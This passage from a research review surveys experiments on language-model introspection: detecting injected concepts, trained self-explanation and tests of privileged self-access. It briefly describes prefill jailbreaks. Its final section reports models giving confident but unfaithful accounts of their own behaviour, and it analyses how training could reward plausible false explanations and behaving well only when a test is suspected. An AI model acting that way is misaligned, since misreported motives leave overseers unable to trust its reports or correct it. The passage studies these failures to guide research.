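With no push, the gate is at 1 and the model answers no. A push of 1 or more in either direction activates one of the carriers and closes the gate. Gemma sometimes responds in the same way to opposite pushes, which a detector that only measured how far the activity had moved towards "yes" could not do. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting, both a push from one towards the other and its exact opposite triggered detection 23 per cent of the time.

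Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25 per cent of the time. Small groups of evidence carriers had far less effect, probably because each carrier contributes so little. The gates' characteristic response was much weaker in the base model, so later training seems to have built this part of the circuit.

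Gemma also seems to detect more than it reports. Macar and colleagues used 400 words to train one fixed vector to help the model answer correctly, then tested it on 100 other words. The measured detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. They concluded that the vector mainly made the model more likely to report what it had already detected.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept early in a conversation and asked about it later. The model nearly always denied the injection, but its middle layers contained clear signs of a "yes" that grew weaker in the last few layers. When they gave the model an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

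### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's models had to both detect an injected concept and name it, which could require different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections at the best layer, but it did not correctly name more than 14 per cent at any layer. Llama detected at most 32 per cent and correctly named at most 13 per cent.

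Three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If Qwen had partly recognised the concepts, it should have guessed related words, such as "ship" for "ocean". Llama's most frequent wrong guess was also "apple", and both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words.

Other experiments further separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. If the model's previous turn already contained the injected word, the model named the concept much more often but was only a little better at detecting the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but named the right word much less often if they had injected it in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words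 for wrong ones. It seems that the continuing injection gradually pushes the model towards the right word, and that the model often guesses "apple" before this happens.

Naming an injected concept can be fairly easy once a model has said that it detects one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes tests on Mamba-3 and Nemotron in which the experimenters began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply the word. Mamba-3's most likely next word was the injected one for 49 of 101 concepts, and Nemotron's was for 93 of 99. A tendency to write the injected word would be enough to produce this result. Macar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma uses largely separate mechanisms for detecting and naming, and that naming depends on later layers.

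Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings to Nisbett and Wilson's because the models detect something real and then make up what it was. This also resembles how, on one view, people feel doubt through monitoring and describe it through interpretation. In the models, however, the "interpretation" may be only a default guess or a tendency to produce a word.

Some evidence suggests that models have a little more access to the content than this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts and measured how much the model's answers revealed about which one they had injected. With the helpful explanation, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment does not clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being pushed to say it.

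### Whether the reports are about the model

Even successful detection might show only that a model responds to something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with bread.

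Llama and Qwen models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Singh and colleagues then asked the models whether their prompt had been altered, their activations had been altered, or neither. Llama did little better than chance and usually chose altered activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

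The control shows that these models cannot tell where an unusual state came from, but they may still detect the state. If somebody tells a man that he is obsessed with bread, he will probably think about bread. If he then reports an intrusive thought, he is right about having the thought, even if he is wrong about who put it there. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source, but they object that the results can be explained without such monitoring.

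Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. The program could detect injections reliably, but it would not represent any state as its own. Carruthers made the same kind of objection to experiments on monkeys, and more accurate detection would not answer it in either case. Macar and colleagues' circuit is more complicated than a single threshold, but it is still an anomaly detector. To answer the objection, researchers would have to find a representation in the model that is about another of its representations, and show that the model uses it.

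Lederman and Mahowald's control questions give another reason for caution. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two well, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It still reported injected thoughts more often than anything else at that layer, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

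A model can also fail to report a state that affects its behavior, even when researchers can easily find that state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting models with a pattern for pain, which changed their behavior and remained detectable where they formed their answers. The models could be trained to name the pattern perfectly, but without that training they reported it no more often than after comparable control injections, apart from a single difference of 2.2 percentage points.

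Most of these objections come from open models, whose activations anyone can alter. Lindsey's strongest results came from Claude models released in 2025, which only Anthropic can examine in this way. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concluded that much of the apparent introspection could have other explanations, and that researchers with access to the most capable models now have to show that those models are different. His conclusion seems fair for the claim that models monitor their own thoughts. The more modest claim, that some models detect certain disturbances that are not visible in the text, has held up in several models.

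### Self-reports that come with other skills

Injection is an artificial test, and other experiments have looked for self-knowledge that develops while a model learns an ordinary task. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, it chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and other features. Each character gave each feature a random weight, so the model could not guess the weights from common sense. The researchers rewarded only correct choices and never told the model the weights. Later, in a separate conversation, they asked it how much each feature mattered.

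Partway through training, the model chose well but described its choices badly. The weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had rewarded accurate reports.

Atkinson and colleagues found that the model had come to store the preferences five or six layers earlier. They propose that this put the information where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use it. To test this, they trained a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences accurately, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. This is some of the best evidence that a model can describe itself by reusing an ability it already had, because moving the information was enough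 to improve the description.

However, the model may have learned that Samsa dislikes noise and used this fact both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. In that case, its report was accurate because its choices relied on the same fact about the character, and it need not have observed its own decisions.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a simpler example in *Me, Myself, and π*. They trained a small model to begin its answers to certain questions with randomly chosen words. The model became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never been trained on. It had learned to connect each prompt with a word, and could use that connection to answer a question about itself.

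They also found that large models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, which suggests privileged access. But Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found models are better at predicting other models that resemble them. Since every model resembles itself most closely, it could predict its own behaviour better than other models can without observing its own processing.

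Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) proposes a more general account of what models can report. It describes a workspace in Claude made up of a small set of activity patterns. Each pattern is linked to a word, and the model can use them for silent reasoning. Claude can report and change the contents of these patterns when asked, but is less able to report the rest of its activity. This arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. It resembles the global broadcast in Carruthers's theory. If Claude works this way, it can report a thought because it keeps the thought in a form that many of its processes can use, including those that produce words. That would explain some state knowledge but very little mechanism knowledge, since the processes that put a word into the workspace would stay hidden from Claude.

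### By-product or exaptation

Buss and colleagues count a re-used ability as an exaptation only if its new use has a function. For a language model, this would mean the new use improved its performance in training, so that training tended to keep or strengthen it.

| Ability | What training rewarded | What the model may re-use | Did self-report improve performance in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
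| Noticing an injected concept | Better answers to ordinary questions | Responses to unusual activity, and a default "no" | No, because there were no injections |
| Disowning words that someone else wrote for it | Predicting text, and later resisting manipulation | Its earlier prediction of what it would say | Possibly |
| Describing a character's preferences | Choosing as the character would | Stored preferences, and the ability to put things into words | No, because only choices earned a reward |
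| Reporting a word it is silently using | Predicting text and solving problems | Patterns that it uses for reasoning | Unknown |

A model's ability to notice an injected concept is a by-product. The ability works to some extent, but it contributed nothing to the model's success, so training cannot have favoured it. On the etiological theory it has no function yet, like a bacterium's first resistance to an antibiotic. Researchers have found a use for the ability, but it is not an "exaptation" in Buss and colleagues' sense, because the researchers' experiments did not shape the model.

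The ability to disown words that someone else wrote is a better candidate for a by-product that training later put to use. Users sometimes write the beginning of a model's answer to trick it into continuing with something it would normally refuse to say, and developers train models to resist this. Comparing those words with what it had been about to say would help a model resist. The ability to make this comparison could have first developed for predicting text, and training could then have refined it for this new purpose, as natural selection refined feathers for flight.

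Nobody has yet shown that this happened. Developers could test it by repeating Lindsey's experiment on copies of a model saved before and after it was trained to resist such tricks. If the training strengthened the comparison, injecting "bread" should increase how often the later copy claims it meant to say the word by more than it does for the earlier copy.

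## Attempts to train models to explain their own workings

The models that detected injected thoughts had never been rewarded for doing so. Other researchers directly reward models for describing themselves correctly, an ability that natural selection may never have directly favored in our ancestors.

### Finding a correct answer to reward

To know which descriptions to reward, researchers first measure something about the network and then ask the model about it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B". The researchers delete the hint and ask again, and this time the model answers D. They now know the correct answer to the question "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" Training makes the model more likely to give that answer by reducing the loss

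L = −log p(e | q)

where q is the question about the model and e is the description that the measurement supports.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used this test and two that go further inside the network. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" while replacing part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The model being trained had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the other, the model being trained had to describe a feature, which is a direction in the model's activity that responds to some kind of text. For example, "city names" is a good description of a direction that is active at the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris. The researchers asked about a direction by inserting it into the input as if it were a word.

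### Comparing a model with an outsider

A correct self-description could still come from general knowledge about language models. In 2024, Felix Binder, Owain Evans and colleagues introduced a test for this, in which they trained one model to predict its own responses and a second model to predict the first one's. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues report in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that each model predicted itself better than other models could.

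This suggests a limited kind of privileged access. A model could silently work out its response and then report the part the question asked about, much as someone can find the last word of a proverb by reciting it in their head. It could do this without being able to explain why it would respond that way.

Li and colleagues applied the same comparison to facts about a model's internal workings.

| What the model had to describe | Trained on itself | Different model, trained on the same facts | Itself, without training |
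|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal activity (Qwen) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of deleting a hint (Qwen) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Meaning of a feature (Llama), score out of 100 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |

Training made a large difference, and models did better at describing themselves than at describing others. For features, this advantage seems to come from a shared internal format. A model can easily read features in its own format, but so can any other model that uses nearly the same one. An older Llama model with the same architecture and similar training scored 77.0 when it described the newer one's features, at least as well as the newer model did itself. A much larger Llama scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activity. In general, the more a model's activity resembled the target's,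 the better it described the target's features.

The shared format is a less natural explanation for the hint test, where the models received only text. But Qwen could have silently answered the question without the hint and reported the result. That would be privileged access, since another model would find it harder to imitate Qwen, but Qwen would not need to observe how it reached an answer.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

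Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report what their choices depended on. They gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 50 example choices by each of 100 fictional characters. For instance, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The researchers randomly set how much weight each character gave to each feature of the options, and the examples didn't include these weights.

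The researchers then compared the weights that each model's later choices implied with the weights it reported in separate conversations.

| Correlation between weights used and weights reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models that had not seen the examples | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights before this training and about 55 per cent afterwards, based on the squared correlations. The highest correlation that anyone has found in people is about 0.80, which is equivalent to about 64 per cent.

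The improvement also extended to preferences that researchers had not trained into the models. When the models made choices for new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, so the models probably had not just learned to recite particular sets of weights. But common sense helps more in guessing these preferences than the trained ones, since other models probably have similar ideas about what Jean Valjean would eat. To separate self-knowledge from good guessing, researchers could ask another model to guess the same weights.

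Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without inspecting how it makes its choices. The same may be true of the model that chose for Samsa.

### Training small models to locate a disturbance

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain injected a concept into a model's activity while it read one of ten sentences, and trained the model to identify that sentence. Before training, a Llama model with 1 billion weights was right 9.6 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. After training, it averaged 60.6 per cent. Training with random noise instead of concepts raised the average to only 14.9 per cent, and training with concepts always injected at the same layer raised it to 28.2 per cent.

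They then tested the model on a task it had not practised, which was to decide which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its average rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. They describe this as generalisation, although guessing would give 50 per cent. The model reached 100 per cent at some combinations of layer and strength, so something had transferred, but since its average was near 50, it must have chosen the weaker injection more often than not at others. On the original task, two larger Llama models improved less than this one, one from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent and the other from 16.8 to 28.3.

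This is good evidence that training can teach a model to report a disturbance, but much weaker evidence that the model has a general ability to monitor itself. Knowing where a disturbance occurred also reveals little about how the model normally works.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to describe itself also changes it, so the facts that researchers measured beforehand may no longer be true. The model could learn to describe accurately how it worked before the training.

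Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen on facts about its original behaviour while adding a penalty for changing that behaviour:

L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(original ‖ current)

The second term measures how much the model's ordinary answers have changed, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalised. Some of the model's behaviour changed despite the penalty. When a hint affected the old and new behaviour differently, the model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although all its training examples described the old. Without the penalty, it described its old behaviour more accurately than its new behaviour.

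In another experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. For 90.5 per cent of these questions, it still correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer. A model that had never learned the answers predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance. The ability to explain had therefore extended to behaviour the model learned separately.

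The researchers also looked for a connection inside the model between its answers and its explanations. They replaced its activity at many points and found that the replacements that changed its answer also tended to change its explanation (r = 0.89). Some correlation is inevitable because the model has to read the same question in both cases, but the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The training seems to have taught the model to base its explanations on some of the same processing that produces its answers.

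The method tolerates a fair number of mistakes in the training examples. The Qwen model still learned to describe itself when the researchers made 30 per cent of the examples wrong at random, but not when they made 40 per cent wrong. However, it also learned, though less accurately, from descriptions of a Llama model's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases, so the proportion of mistakes cannot be all that matters.

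### The dispute over privileged access

People disagree about whether models have privileged access partly because they define introspection differently. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, then infers from the sentence whether its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) was high or low.

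Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would count reading one's own temperature off a thermometer as introspection. A man who sees the reading can correctly say he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees it. On their definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because a model that gets an answer in one step has an advantage over an outsider who needs thousands of tests to get the same answer.

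They asked four GPT and Gemini models whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. This is a fair reply to the elephant example, but it shows little about introspection in general, because software usually applies the temperature after the network has calculated how likely each word is, so the network has no internal state that registers it.

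In another kind of test, researchers sorted short descriptions of behaviour into two groups according to a model's own activity as it read them, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues later found that a simple classifier that used only the words, before the model had processed them, predicted the groups just as well. When they defined groups that had nothing to do with the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group. They also argue that privileged access would not be enough to show introspection, because a model relies on its hidden activity even when it judges whether a review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

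Evidence for an advantage came in February 2026 from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain simple predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each one would say about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

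gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable.

However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, because it should avoid taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

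In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the other model's, using 23,944 examples for each version. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, since the other predicted it equally well.

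The two results are compatible because the outside models had different evidence. Those in Mayne and colleagues' study were given only one answer to explain, whereas those in Karvonen and colleagues' study had learned thousands of facts about the model in question. A model may explain itself better than an outside model with little evidence about it, but no better than one with plenty. Only Karvonen and colleagues' comparison tests for privileged access, because both models had the same evidence.

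Karvonen and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues', since both groups compared the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that on varied tasks a model has to learn a great deal about its general behaviour before any inside information helps. Silent rehearsal could also explain the difference. A model can work out which letter it would choose without a hint, but it can hardly rehearse dozens of long replies to find out how often they would contain a mistake. If that is the reason, the advantage should shrink as the behaviour becomes longer and more variable, which researchers could test.

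### Studying a copy

A model can also be studied from the outside by another copy of itself. The investigating copy can ask thirty others the same question, then change one word and ask again, which a psychologist cannot do with copies of herself. If the copies being studied are never told what the investigator expects, they also cannot set out to defy the prediction.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system for investigations of this kind. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and looks for surprising behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses,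 so the original names had evidently misled Gemma about what the function did.

The investigator was usually Claude Opus, but the researchers also had a large Qwen model investigate itself. After they trained it on the results, the Qwen model was much better at predicting how edits would change its behaviour, and did about as well as Opus did from reading the same conversations. So a model can learn about itself from experiments on its own copies, without a stronger investigator.

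Such experiments can reveal causes that a model's own account leaves out. Researchers asked a small Qwen model to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the model gave a sensible reason and left out the effect of position.

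These experiments change a model's input and observe its output. Karvonen and colleagues also looked inside the model. They gave Opus three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as lists of features, and asked it to predict the effects of edits to Gemma's prompts. They scored it by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. One tool's descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause produced the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

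The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Ordinary behaviour is harder to explain, because its cause is often an unremarkable detail of the prompt. Investigators in this test could use the tools only to read the model's activity, not to alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. A model other than Gemma used the tools, but a copy of Gemma would have had to work from the same descriptions.

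By November 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues listed models interpreting themselves as one of six approaches to understanding networks. Li and colleagues combined the inside and outside routes by training a copy of a model to explain the original, which they kept fixed. They fed the original's activity into the copy, which could read it because the two had started out identical, but the copy was still examining another system.

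### Better reports or knowledge of mechanism

Both routes have given models some knowledge of their own mechanisms, but most of it concerns which factors affect an answer rather than how they produce it. A woman who learned that she would fail to recognise her brother without his beard would know something about how she recognises him, but not what her visual system does with the beard. Similarly, a model that can predict the effect of renaming "max" has learned one cause of its mistake, but not the steps between the name and the mistake.

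A model that predicts what happens when researchers replace its internal activity comes closer to explaining its own workings, because it needs information about which parts of the network affect its answer. But each correct prediction covers only one result, and a model could make thousands of them without being able to describe the calculation.

Full explanations from a model are hard to grade. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write out the causes of their behaviour. These explanations helped weak models predict what the trained models would do, but made strong models worse at it, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The smaller Qwen model learned to cite hints as causes almost regardless of whether they had affected its answer. It reported that a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question 84 per cent of the time when the opinion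 had changed it, and 82 per cent of the time when it had not.

The official descriptions used for scoring can also be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest score. Only about 27 per cent were clear mistakes by the trained model, while in 43.5 per cent the official description was vague or wrong. For example, the trained model correctly described one feature, which responded to phrases such as "rather than", as marking comparisons and contrasts. It got no credit because the official description linked the feature to technical and computational terms.

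The danger is greatest when nobody measures the cause and a grader rewards whatever sounds right. Suppose a model picks a programme because it is first on the list. A grader who has not run the experiment accepts "it was a big hit" 90 per cent of the time and "it was first" 20 per cent of the time. If researchers measure the real cause in a fraction m of cases and reward only the truth in those, the average rewards are

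truth: m + 0.2(1 − m)

plausible reason: 0.9(1 − m)

Training rewards the true reason more than the plausible one only if m is above about 0.41. Below that, it favours the plausible reason, even if the model has the information to give the true one.

Measuring more cases would help only if the model could not tell which ones researchers were likely to check. Researchers can check whether deleting a hint changes an answer, but they have no such test for many of the questions they most want answered, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. A model could learn to report the effect of hints accurately and to explain its motives convincingly, whether or not those explanations were true, and it would score the same as a model that was honest about both.
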